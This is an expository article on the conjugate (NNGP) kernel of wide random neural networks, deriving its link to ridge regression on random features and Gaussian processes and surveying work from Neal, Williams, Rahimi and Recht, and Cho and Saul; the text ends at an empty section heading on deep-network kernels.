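# The conjugate kernel (NNGP kernel) of a deep network, and why it equals a linear model on random hidden features

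## Random networks, linear models and kernels

The conjugate kernel measures the similarity of any two inputs to a neural network. If a network has random weights, the inner product of its last hidden layer's activations on the two inputs, divided by the layer's width, approximates this kernel. As the layers widen, the approximation depends less on the random weights and converges to the conjugate kernel. The closely related neural network Gaussian process kernel (NNGP kernel) is the covariance between the random network's outputs at the two inputs.

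If we train only the last layer of a random network, its predictions depend on the hidden layers only through the similarities these kernels measure. For very wide layers, we can therefore compute the predictions from a formula instead of running the network. This gives theorists a deep network they can solve exactly, and a baseline for measuring what training the hidden layers adds. The argument first needs some background on random initialisation, ridge regression, kernels and Gaussian processes.

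### A network with random weights

A fully connected network passes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, the activation function. Two common choices are tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The width $N$ is the number of neurons in a layer. If $h_j^{l}(x)$ stands for the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, then

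$$z_i^{l}(x) = b_i^{l} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{l}\,h_j^{l-1}(x), \qquad h_i^{l}(x) = \phi\big(z_i^{l}(x)\big).$$

In the first layer the sum runs over the $d$ input numbers instead. After the last hidden layer comes the readout, a plain weighted sum with no activation function:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$, without a layer index, is an activation in the last hidden layer.

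Before training, every weight and bias takes an independent random value with mean zero. As in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017), biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs to the neuron ($d$ in the first layer). The user chooses $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, which do not depend on the network's width.

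The division by $N$ is what keeps the activations finite. Hold the previous layer's activations fixed and look at the spread of $z_i^l$ over the random weights. The weights are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[z_i^{l}(x)\big] = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j^{l-1}(x)^2.$$

The right-hand side contains an average of $N$ squared activations, which does not grow with $N$. Without the division by $N$, the sum would grow without bound as the layer widened. Dividing by $N^2$ instead would shrink this term to zero as $N$ grew, leaving only the bias.

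The effect is large at ordinary widths. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) passes random data through 20 tanh layers whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 at every width. At width 16, each layer multiplies the variance by about $16 \times 0.05^2 = 0.04$, so almost no variance remains after 20 layers. At width 256 the factor is 0.64, so the variance still shrinks at each layer. With a weight variance of one over the number of inputs, the variance after 20 layers was 0.026, 0.023 and 0.027 for widths 16, 64 and 256. These values are small because tanh squashes its input, but they hardly change with width.

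ReLU needs a larger $\sigma_w^2$. It sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the mean square, and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ compensates for this. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out, this preserves the second moment but not, strictly, the variance, because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. The second moment is what matters here because the conjugate kernel of an input with itself is a mean square activation.

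Software often uses a slightly different rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the common choice, a weight variance of $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$, which balances the forward signal against the backward gradients during training. When the hidden layers are frozen, no gradients need to pass back through them, so only the number of inputs matters.

### A linear model on fixed features

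In a random feature model, every hidden weight is frozen at its random value and only the readout is trained. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) describes this model as a tractable framework for studying how networks train and generalise. It is tractable because the hidden layers are a fixed function that maps $x$ to a list of $N$ numbers, $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_N(x))$. If we leave aside the readout's bias for now, the network's output is $f(x) = w^\top h(x)$, where $w$ is the vector of readout weights. This output can be highly nonlinear in $x$, but it is linear in $w$, the only thing that training can change.

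Take $n$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Stack the feature lists as the rows of an $n \times N$ matrix $H$ and the targets in a vector $y$. Ridge regression chooses the $w$ that minimises

$$\|y - Hw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

a sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength $\lambda > 0$ is the ridge. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat w = (H^\top H + \lambda I_N)^{-1} H^\top y.$$

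This is the formula from ordinary linear regression, with features in place of raw inputs. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes* that the derivation does not change when a fixed nonlinear transformation is applied to the inputs first.

With more neurons than examples, the $N \times N$ matrix $H^\top H$ has rank at most $n$ and therefore no inverse. The ridge adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue, which makes the matrix invertible. It also pulls the weights toward zero, which biases them but makes them less sensitive to noise in the targets. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, simulates a linear model with 100 examples and 54 variables. The coefficients fitted without a ridge are unbiased but vary widely, and a well-chosen ridge brings them much closer to the true ones and improves the predictions.

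### From features to kernels

The ridge solution has a second form. Multiply out two products:

$$(H^\top H + \lambda I_N)\,H^\top \;=\; H^\top H H^\top + \lambda H^\top \;=\; H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I_n).$$

Now multiply by the inverse of the first bracket from the left and by the inverse of the last bracket from the right. Both inverses exist because $\lambda > 0$. The result is

$$(H^\top H + \lambda I_N)^{-1} H^\top = H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I_n)^{-1}.$$

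The identity has nothing to do with neural networks in particular; *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) uses it, with the same proof, for ensembles of decision trees. Put into the ridge solution, it turns the prediction at a new input $x$ into

$$\hat f(x) = h(x)^\top \hat w = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I_n)^{-1} y,$$

where $K = HH^\top$ is the $n \times n$ table of inner products $h(x_i)^\top h(x_j)$ between training examples, and $k(x)$ is the list of the $n$ inner products $h(x_i)^\top h(x)$.

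The features themselves have dropped out, and only inner products between examples remain. For 500 examples and 10,000 neurons, the first form requires solving for 10,000 unknowns and the second for 500. The second form also still makes sense when $N$ goes to infinity, provided the inner products behave. As they stand they do not, since each is a sum of $N$ terms. Dividing $K$, $k(x)$ and $\lambda$ all by $N$ leaves the prediction unchanged and fixes the problem. The rescaled inner product

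$$\hat C(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j(x)\,h_j(x')$$

is the empirical conjugate kernel, and the ridge that goes with it is $\lambda/N$.

A kernel is a symmetric function $k(x,x')$ of two inputs for which the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative, whatever the inputs $x_i$ and coefficients $c_i$. Inner products of features satisfy this condition because the sum is then the squared length of $\sum_i c_i h(x_i)$. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) informally describes a kernel as a function that outputs the similarity of two points. Its first example is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/\gamma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. This kernel involves no network, but we can still use it in the prediction formula above. Using a kernel in that formula is called kernel ridge regression,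 or kernel regression for short.

Suppose there is a single training example $x_1$ with $k(x_1,x_1) = 1$ and target $y_1 = 1$, and the ridge is 0.1. At a new point with similarity 0.5 to $x_1$, the prediction is $0.5/1.1 \approx 0.45$. At $x_1$ itself it is $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, slightly below the target because of the ridge. At a point with similarity zero it is 0. With more examples, the prediction is still a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, and the inverse matrix sets the weights so that near-duplicate examples do not count twice.

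If the ridge shrinks to zero and $K$ is invertible, the formula becomes $k(x)^\top K^{-1} y$, which fits every training target exactly. With more neurons than examples, infinitely many readouts do this, and ridge regression converges to the one with the smallest $\|w\|$, the minimum-norm solution. This is because $\hat w$ has the form $H^\top \alpha$ for some vector $\alpha$, and any other exact fit is $\hat w + v$ with $Hv = 0$. Such a $v$ is perpendicular to $H^\top \alpha$, so adding it increases the norm of the weights. *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes* (2021) observes that the kernel formulas for ridge regression and exact interpolation differ only by the added $\lambda I$.

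### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean function, here zero, and its covariance function $k(x,x')$ determine its distribution. The covariance function is always a kernel. If $k(x,x')$ is large, the function takes similar values at $x$ and $x'$ in most draws.

The ridge model is already a Gaussian process if its features are fixed and its readout weights are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, as at initialisation. Any set of values $f(x) = w^\top h(x)$ then consists of weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so the values are jointly Gaussian, with covariance $\sigma_w^2\,\hat C(x,x')$. This holds at any width, as long as the hidden layers stay fixed.

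Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as one draw from such a process, observed at the training inputs with added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to work out what the observations imply about $f(x)$ at a new input. Try a prediction $\sum_i a_i y_i$. Its expected squared error is

$$k(x,x) - 2\,a^\top k(x) + a^\top (K + \sigma^2 I_n)\,a,$$

and the choice $a = (K+\sigma^2 I_n)^{-1}k(x)$ makes it smallest. For Gaussian variables the best linear prediction is also the mean of the conditional distribution, and the error left over is its variance. The distribution of $f(x)$ given the data, the posterior, is therefore Gaussian with

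$$\text{mean } \; k(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I_n)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance } \; k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I_n)^{-1} k(x).$$

The posterior mean of Gaussian process regression is the kernel ridge regression formula with the noise variance as the ridge. Kanagawa and colleagues trace this result to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. They explain that both methods project the unknown value onto the span of the data, in two spaces with the same geometry. Their version of ridge regression averages the squared errors over the $n$ examples instead of summing them, so the matching ridge is $\sigma^2/n$.

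The Gaussian process also gives a predictive variance. In the one-example case above, with noise variance 0.1, this variance is $1 - 0.5^2/1.1 \approx 0.77$ at the half-similar point and about 0.09 at the training point. Given the kernel and the noise level, the variance at a given point depends only on where the training inputs lie, so it doesn't change even if the targets $y$ are wildly inconsistent with the kernel.

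Hastie gives the same correspondence in terms of weights, in which the ridge $\lambda$ equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the prior variance of a weight. If the readout weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, then $\lambda = N\sigma^2/\sigma_w^2$, so the ridge on the weights must grow in proportion to the width $N$ to keep the noise level fixed.

### Two names for nearly the same kernel

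So far the hidden layers were fixed. Now let all the weights be random, hidden layers and readout alike, and restore the readout's bias. Different readout weights are independent with mean zero, so every cross term drops out of the covariance between the network's outputs at two inputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big) = \mathbb{E}[b^2]+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}\big[h_j(x)\,h_j(x')\big] = \sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_1(x)\,h_1(x')\big].$$

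The last step works because all $N$ neurons in a layer have the same distribution and each $\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]$ is $\sigma_w^2/N$, so the factor $1/N$ cancels the $N$ equal terms. The infinite-width limit of $\mathbb{E}[h_1(x)h_1(x')]$ is the conjugate kernel $C(x,x')$. The limit of the whole right-hand side is the NNGP kernel:

$$K_{\text{NNGP}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,C(x,x').$$

The NNGP kernel differs from the conjugate kernel $C$ only by a scale $\sigma_w^2$ and an added constant. Both come from the readout; $C$ already includes the variances of the hidden layers. The scale only rescales the ridge. Without a bias, regression with the NNGP kernel and ridge $\sigma^2$ gives the same predictions as regression with the conjugate kernel and ridge $\sigma^2/\sigma_w^2$, and with no ridge the two kernels give the same predictions. The constant acts as a bias, which is an extra feature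 with the same value for every input.

Authors use the names "conjugate kernel" and "NNGP kernel" inconsistently. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) treats them as synonyms. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) uses "conjugate kernel" for the matrix of inner products in a network of finite width, while *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* (2023) includes the readout's bias, which adds a constant to the kernel. These differences have little effect on the theory, but they can make two correct formulas appear to disagree. The neural tangent kernel, which governs very wide networks when all their layers are trained, is a different object.

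Training the readout of a frozen random network fits a linear model on its random hidden features. With a ridge penalty, this is exactly equivalent, at any width, to kernel regression with the network's empirical conjugate kernel. The empirical kernel depends on the random weights, but as the layers widen with the training set fixed, it converges to the conjugate kernel, which can be computed without sampling any weights. The trained readout's predictions then converge to those of kernel regression with the conjugate kernel.

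## Networks with one hidden layer, 1994 to 2009

The first conjugate kernels came from networks with a single hidden layer, and two groups of researchers arrived at them for different reasons. Bayesian statisticians wanted to know what random weights assume about the function behind the data, and they made the hidden layer infinitely wide to find out. Researchers in kernel methods already had a kernel they liked and wanted a cheaper substitute, so they approximated it with a finite layer of random neurons. Both groups were working with the same average over the random weights $u$ of one hidden neuron:

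$$C(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\phi(u\cdot x)\,\phi(u\cdot x')\big].$$

The bias counts here as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With one hidden layer, this average is the expected value of the empirical conjugate kernel at every width, so widening the layer only reduces the scatter around it.

### Neal's infinite networks

A network overfits when it reproduces accidents of its training examples and then predicts new ones badly. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, recalls that around 1990 people usually tried to prevent overfitting by limiting the number of layers and hidden neurons, penalising large weights, or stopping training early, though sometimes they stopped early only because their computers were too slow to reach the point of overfitting. On the view that a network's size must be limited to prevent overfitting, a network with infinitely many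 neurons made no sense.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that represents your beliefs before seeing any data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, and the prediction is an average over all the networks, weighted by their posterior probability. Since this procedure never selects a single best-fitting network, a large network is not harmful in itself. Its size should depend on what you believe about the problem, and Neal argues that the function we need is seldom a sum of three tanh curves, which favours many neurons. But it is hard to say whether one prior over thousands of weights is more sensible than another, because such a distribution has no obvious meaning.

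Neal (1994), in the technical report *Priors for Infinite Networks*, studied the functions that the random weights produce. The argument uses the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small, independent random terms with finite variance is approximately Gaussian. The output of a network with one hidden layer is the bias plus a sum of $N$ terms $w_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x)$, one for each neuron, where the readout weights $w_j$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. At a single input, these terms are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero. A bounded activation such as tanh guarantees that their variance is finite, so the sum's distribution approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows.

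For several inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$, neuron $j$ contributes a list of $k$ numbers, $w_j\phi(u_j\cdot x_1),\dots,w_j\phi(u_j\cdot x_k)$, which depend on one another because they share the weights $u_j$ and $w_j$. The lists from different neurons are independent, so the multivariate central limit theorem still applies. In the limit, the $k$ outputs are therefore jointly Gaussian for any choice of inputs, which makes the random function a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NNGP kernel.

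The number of neurons no longer appears in the description, so there is no need to limit it to prevent overfitting. The activation function and the variances of the weights now control how complicated the function is. In Neal's examples, a smooth activation gives smooth random functions, and for nearby inputs the correlation between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ falls below 1 by an amount roughly proportional to $|x-x'|^2$. A step function makes this drop roughly proportional to $|x-x'|$, and the functions are locally as rough as Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jostled particle. Larger input weights give functions with more wiggles.

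In this limit, each readout weight shrinks to zero as the layer widens, so no single neuron has a noticeable effect on the output. Neal also considered weights from heavy-tailed distributions, which produce very large values much more often than a Gaussian does. These weights can be drawn from a stable distribution of index $\alpha$, for which the sum of $N$ independent draws, multiplied by $N^{-1/\alpha}$, has the same distribution as a single draw. The Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, so its weights shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. The Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, has $\alpha = 1$, so its width must shrink like $1/N$.

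In a layer of 10,000 neurons, Gaussian readout weights with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N = 0.01$ practically never exceed 0.1 in size, which is ten standard deviations from zero. Cauchy weights of width $1/N$ are mostly far smaller than 0.01, but on average about six of them exceed 0.1 in size, and this number stays the same as the layer gets wider. Under the Cauchy prior, a few neurons therefore keep a visible effect on the output. Neal describes these neurons as hidden features that the network can find in the data and that several outputs can share.

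With a Cauchy prior on the readout, the hidden layer still has a conjugate kernel, but the kernel no longer determines the distribution of the output. There is no practical way to do inference directly with the limiting process, and Neal concludes that "actual networks might be useful after all". The kernel description therefore depends on the prior as well as the width.

### Williams's arcsine kernel

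The central limit theorem guarantees a Gaussian process but gives its covariance only as an expectation, which must be evaluated for each pair of inputs before the regression formula can be used. In *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), Williams pointed out that Neal had given an existence proof, then calculated the covariance for two kinds of hidden neuron.

The first kind uses the error function

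$$\mathrm{erf}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}\,dt,$$

an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that looks very much like tanh after rescaling. Let $\tilde x = (1, x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the input with its extra 1 for the bias, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden weights. The conjugate kernel is then

$$C(x,x') = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{2\,\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(1+2\,\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x)\,(1+2\,\tilde x'^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x')}}\right).$$

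Williams put a dummy factor inside one of the error functions, differentiated with respect to it, integrated by parts and recognised the derivative of an arcsine. A shorter derivation uses the fact that if you add Gaussian noise of variance 1/2 to a number $z$, the average sign of the result is exactly $\mathrm{erf}(z)$. So the expected product of the error functions of two Gaussian variables equals the expected product of the variables' signs after independent noise of this kind is added to each.

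Two zero-mean Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho = \cos\theta$ have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$. To see this, represent the variables by two arrows at an angle $\theta$, and note that a line through the origin in a random direction passes between them with that probability. The expected product of the signs is therefore $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, which is the same as $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. The noise adds 1/2 to each variance and nothing to the covariance, so

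$$\rho = \frac{\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x+\tfrac12)(\tilde x'^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x'+\tfrac12)}}.$$

Multiplying top and bottom by 2 gives Williams's formula.

Suppose $\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x = 1$ for both inputs. If the inputs are identical, the kernel is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac23 \approx 0.46$. If $\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x' = 0.5$, it is about 0.22, and if $\tilde x^\top\Sigma\,\tilde x' = 0$, it is zero. For very large inputs the noise becomes negligible and the kernel approaches $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. For opposite inputs this limit is −1, because most neurons saturate at +1 for one input and at −1 for the other.

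Most kernels in use at the time were stationary, meaning they depended only on the difference $x - x'$. The arcsine kernel is not stationary, because with mean-zero weights it also depends on where $x$ and $x'$ lie relative to the origin.

For the second kind of neuron, Williams used a Gaussian bump $\exp(-|x-u|^2/2\sigma_g^2)$ centred at a random point $u$. If the centres have variance $\sigma_u^2$ in each direction, the kernel is a product of a term that depends on $|x-x'|^2$ and two terms that decay with the distance of each input from the origin. As $\sigma_u$ grows, the decay terms flatten out and the kernel becomes proportional to $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/4\sigma_g^2)$. This has the same form as the earlier example $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/\gamma^2)$, known as the Gaussian kernel. The network gives this kernel only in the limit, where the readout variance has to grow without bound to compensate for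 the centres spreading out, and the central limit theorem no longer applies.

With these formulas, an infinite network can be easier to compute with than a finite one. Prediction takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ training examples, regardless of the number of neurons. The alternative was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the space of weights and averages the predictions of the networks it visits. Williams thought this required a lot of computation and worried about how long it would take to converge.

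Williams expected the gap between a finite network and the infinite one to shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of hidden neurons, and ran a small test of how large $N$ has to be. He drew the data from the Gaussian process, with a single input variable, and computed the finite network's predictions by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The network usually needed hundreds of hidden neurons to perform about as well as the Gaussian process, although ten were enough in some runs. One input variable is an easy case, and the required size also depends on the variances of the weights.

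The variances also have to be fixed in advance. If all the readout weights share one unknown variance, they are not independent, so the central limit theorem does not apply. Williams therefore proposed using the Gaussian process for each setting of the variances, then averaging over the settings. This requires simulating only the few variances instead of all the weights.

### Random neurons that approximate a chosen kernel

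Kernel regression needs the similarity of every pair of training examples, so the computation it requires grows steeply with the size of the data set. The same is true of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that uses a kernel to separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht noted that training an SVM on half a million examples could take days. They proposed replacing the kernel with a short list of random features and fitting a linear model on them.

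Their method works for kernels of the form $k(x-x')$. A classical theorem of Bochner implies that such a kernel, scaled so that $k(0)=1$, is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution $p(\omega)$ over frequency vectors:

$$k(x-x') = \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\big[\cos(\omega\cdot(x-x'))\big].$$

For the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2)$, $p$ is itself a standard Gaussian. The recipe is to draw $D$ frequencies from $p$ and compute

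$$z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\big(\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\dots,\cos(\omega_D\cdot x),\,\sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\dots,\sin(\omega_D\cdot x)\big).$$

Since $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b = \cos(a-b)$, the inner product $z(x)\cdot z(x')$ is the average of $D$ random cosines whose expected value is the kernel.

Rahimi and Recht also give a version with one feature per frequency, $\sqrt2\cos(\omega\cdot x+b)$, where $b$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The product of this feature at $x$ and at $x'$ is $\cos(\omega\cdot(x-x')) + \cos(\omega\cdot(x+x')+2b)$, and the second term averages to zero over $b$. The feature is a hidden neuron with random weights, a random bias and a cosine activation, so the Gaussian kernel is the conjugate kernel of a one-hidden-layer cosine network. Williams had obtained the same kernel eleven years earlier as the limit of his bump neurons. Rahimi and Recht do not mention neural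 networks or Gaussian processes in the main text of their 2007 paper.

The paper does add something the Bayesian work lacked, an explicit bound on the error at finite width. For one fixed pair of inputs,

$$\Pr\big[\,|z(x)\cdot z(x') - k(x-x')| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2\,e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

To be within 0.1 with 99 percent probability, about 1,060 frequencies suffice, whatever the dimension of the input. A second bound covers all pairs of inputs in a region $\mathcal M$ of diameter $\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal M)$ at once:

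$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{x,x'\in\mathcal M}|z(x)\cdot z(x') - k(x-x')| \ge \varepsilon\Big] \le 256\left(\frac{\sigma_p\,\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal M)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\!2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{D\varepsilon^2}{4(d+2)}\right),$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the mean squared length of a frequency vector. This guarantee is much more expensive. With ten input dimensions, the Gaussian kernel above and a region of diameter 10, the same accuracy and confidence require about 104,000 frequencies. Later work sharpened such bounds considerably.

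In practice, far fewer features were often enough. Rahimi and Recht compared ridge regression on the random features with exact SVMs on five standard data sets. On a census task with 18,000 examples, ridge regression with 500 frequencies had a relative error of 5 percent after 36 seconds, while an exact SVM had 9 percent after 13 minutes. On a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, the error was 11.6 percent even with 5,000 frequencies, while an exact SVM reached 2.2 percent in 44 hours. A different set of random features, which records which cell of a random grid an input falls into, matched the 2.2 percent in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht's explanation is that memorising local detail helps on some tasks, and the grid preserves this detail while smooth cosines do not. These experiments compare whole methods, with different training objectives and sometimes different kernels, so they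 are only indirect evidence of how well the features approximate a given kernel.

A year later, Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, dropped the target kernel altogether. They now started from an arbitrary bounded neuron $\phi(x;u)$, drew its parameters from a distribution $p$, and fitted only the output weights. They placed this in an old tradition, since the first neural networks of the perceptron era already had a bottom layer of randomly connected units. Their theorem compares the trained model with the best function of the form

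$$f(x) = \int \alpha(u)\,\phi(x;u)\,du, \qquad |\alpha(u)| \le B\,p(u),$$

where the constant $B$ limits how heavily $f$ may rely on neurons that $p$ rarely draws. With $n$ examples and $N$ random neurons, the extra error on new data is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right) L\,B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $L$ bounds the slope of the loss function. The first term is the price of having limited data, and the second is the price of choosing neurons at random.

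The second term comes from importance sampling. The function $f(x)$ is the average of $\frac{\alpha(u)}{p(u)}\phi(x;u)$ over neurons drawn from $p$, and the ratio is at most $B$ in absolute value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, averaging over $N$ random neurons instead of all of them causes a root-mean-square error of at most $\frac{B}{\sqrt N}\big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\big)$. At 95 percent confidence, this bound is about $0.34B$ for 100 neurons and $0.034B$ for 10,000. If the function needs neurons that $p$ almost never produces, $B$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

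*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* compares random neurons with AdaBoost, which adds simple rules one at a time and picks each to correct the mistakes so far. Both methods used the same rules, which test whether one input variable is above a threshold. AdaBoost needed fewer rules for a given accuracy on all three classification tasks, but random selection reached the same error between ten and a thousand times faster because it selected rules much more quickly. Rahimi and Recht report similar results for random sigmoid neurons, which make the method very similar to an ordinary network with only its readout trained.

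### The arc-cosine kernel for ReLU

In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, set out to find kernels that imitate large neural networks. Deep networks were beginning to do well but were harder to train than SVMs, which had no depth. They considered activation functions that are zero for negative $z$ and equal to $z^m$ for positive $z$, which gives a step function for $m=0$ and ReLU for $m=1$. They multiplied the expectation by 2, which for ReLU amounts to using $\phi(z)=\sqrt2\max(0,z)$. The hidden weights were independent Gaussians with variance 1, and there was no bias.

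The derivation starts by reducing the $d$-dimensional average to two dimensions. The neuron's responses to $x$ and $x'$ depend only on the part of $u$ that lies in the plane through the two inputs, and that part is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. The lengths $\|x\|$ and $\|x'\|$ factor out because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. This leaves two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$. Place the first at angle 0 and the second at angle $\theta$, and write the weight vector in polar coordinates with length $r$ and angle $\psi$. The two responses are then proportional to $r\cos\psi$ and $r\cos(\psi-\theta)$, and both are positive when $\psi$ lies between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. So

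$$C(x,x') = \|x\|\|x'\|\;\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty r^3e^{-r^2/2}\,dr\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\psi\,\cos(\psi-\theta)\,d\psi.$$

The first integral equals 2. In the second, $\cos\psi\cos(\psi-\theta) = \tfrac12[\cos\theta+\cos(2\psi-\theta)]$, which integrates to $\tfrac12[(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta]$. The result is the arc-cosine kernel of degree one:

$$C(x,x') = \frac{\|x\|\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big), \qquad \theta = \arccos\frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|\|x'\|}.$$

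Cho and Saul used a longer derivation, with skewed coordinates and differentiation under the integral sign, because it handles every power $m$ at once. For the step function their formula reduces to $1-\theta/\pi$, which they acknowledge also follows from Williams's earlier result. The table gives values for inputs of length 1.

| Angle between inputs | Inner product $x\cdot x'$ | Step kernel | ReLU kernel |
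|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.109 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU kernel of two orthogonal unit inputs is $1/\pi\approx0.318$. It is positive because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average product is positive even when the two inputs to the neuron are independent. The kernel of two opposite inputs is zero because no neuron responds to both. The kernel of an input $x$ with itself is $\|x\|^2$, so the hidden layer preserves squared length on average, which mattered when Cho and Saul began stacking kernels.

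### Stacked kernels in practice

To imitate a network with more layers, Cho and Saul applied the kernel's feature map to its own output. In effect, they computed the angle between two inputs in the first kernel's feature space and put that angle back into the formula. They tested kernels with one to six levels and three choices of first-layer activation in SVMs, using two sets of small greyscale images that other researchers had designed to compare deep and shallow methods. One task was to decide whether a rectangle is wider than it is tall, and the other was to decide whether a white region is convex.

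On the rectangles, the 18 kernels had error rates between 22.36 and 25.64 percent. The best earlier results were 24.04 percent for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and 22.50 percent for a deep belief net, a multilayer network that first learns features from unlabelled data. On the convex shapes, the kernels had error rates between 17.15 and 20.51 percent, compared with 19.13 percent for the SVM and 18.63 percent for the deep belief net. The best kernel's lead of 0.14 points over the deep belief net on the rectangles is within sampling error for 50,000 test images. Its lead of about 1.5 points on the convex shapes is larger than sampling error, but the best of the 18 kernels was identified by its error on the same test set. Kernels with several levels often did better than those with one.

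Stacking kernels worked well only when the upper levels used the ReLU (degree-one) kernel. Cho and Saul suspected this was because that kernel preserves the length of its inputs, while the step kernel discards it and kernels of higher degree distort it.

On tasks with more than two classes, the same SVMs did poorly compared with deep networks. Cho and Saul then built a hybrid that uses the class labels to select useful features between the kernel layers. On handwritten digits over a background of random pixels, its best error rate was 6.36 percent, compared with 6.73 for a deep belief net and 14.58 for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. On digits over image patches, the deep belief net did better, with 16.31 percent compared with 18.43 for the hybrid. The hybrid learns from the data which features to keep at each layer, so its success is not evidence that the fixed kernel works well alone.

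Nobody had yet proved that stacked kernels describe real deep networks. Cho and Saul showed that one infinitely wide layer gives the arc-cosine kernel, then composed the formula with itself, on the intuition that this should mimic a multilayer network. In a network with two hidden layers, every second-layer neuron receives the same random activations from the first layer. The second-layer neurons are independent only once the first layer is fixed, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them directly. A proof has to show that the randomness of the first layer averages out. Neal had considered networks with several hidden layers in 1994, but found mixtures of Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors the most interesting case. In 2022, Neal credited Lee and colleagues with applying the central limit theorem, in 2017, to each layer in turn.

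Williams, Rahimi and Recht, and Cho and Saul did not relate the kernel of a wide network to the predictions that the same network would make after gradient descent. Williams's predictor is an average over a posterior and is computed without training a network. Rahimi and Recht did train readouts on random neurons, but they treated the method as a fast substitute for kernel machines or boosting. Cho and Saul used their kernels in an SVM.

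## Building the kernel of a deep network layer by layer, 2009 to 2020

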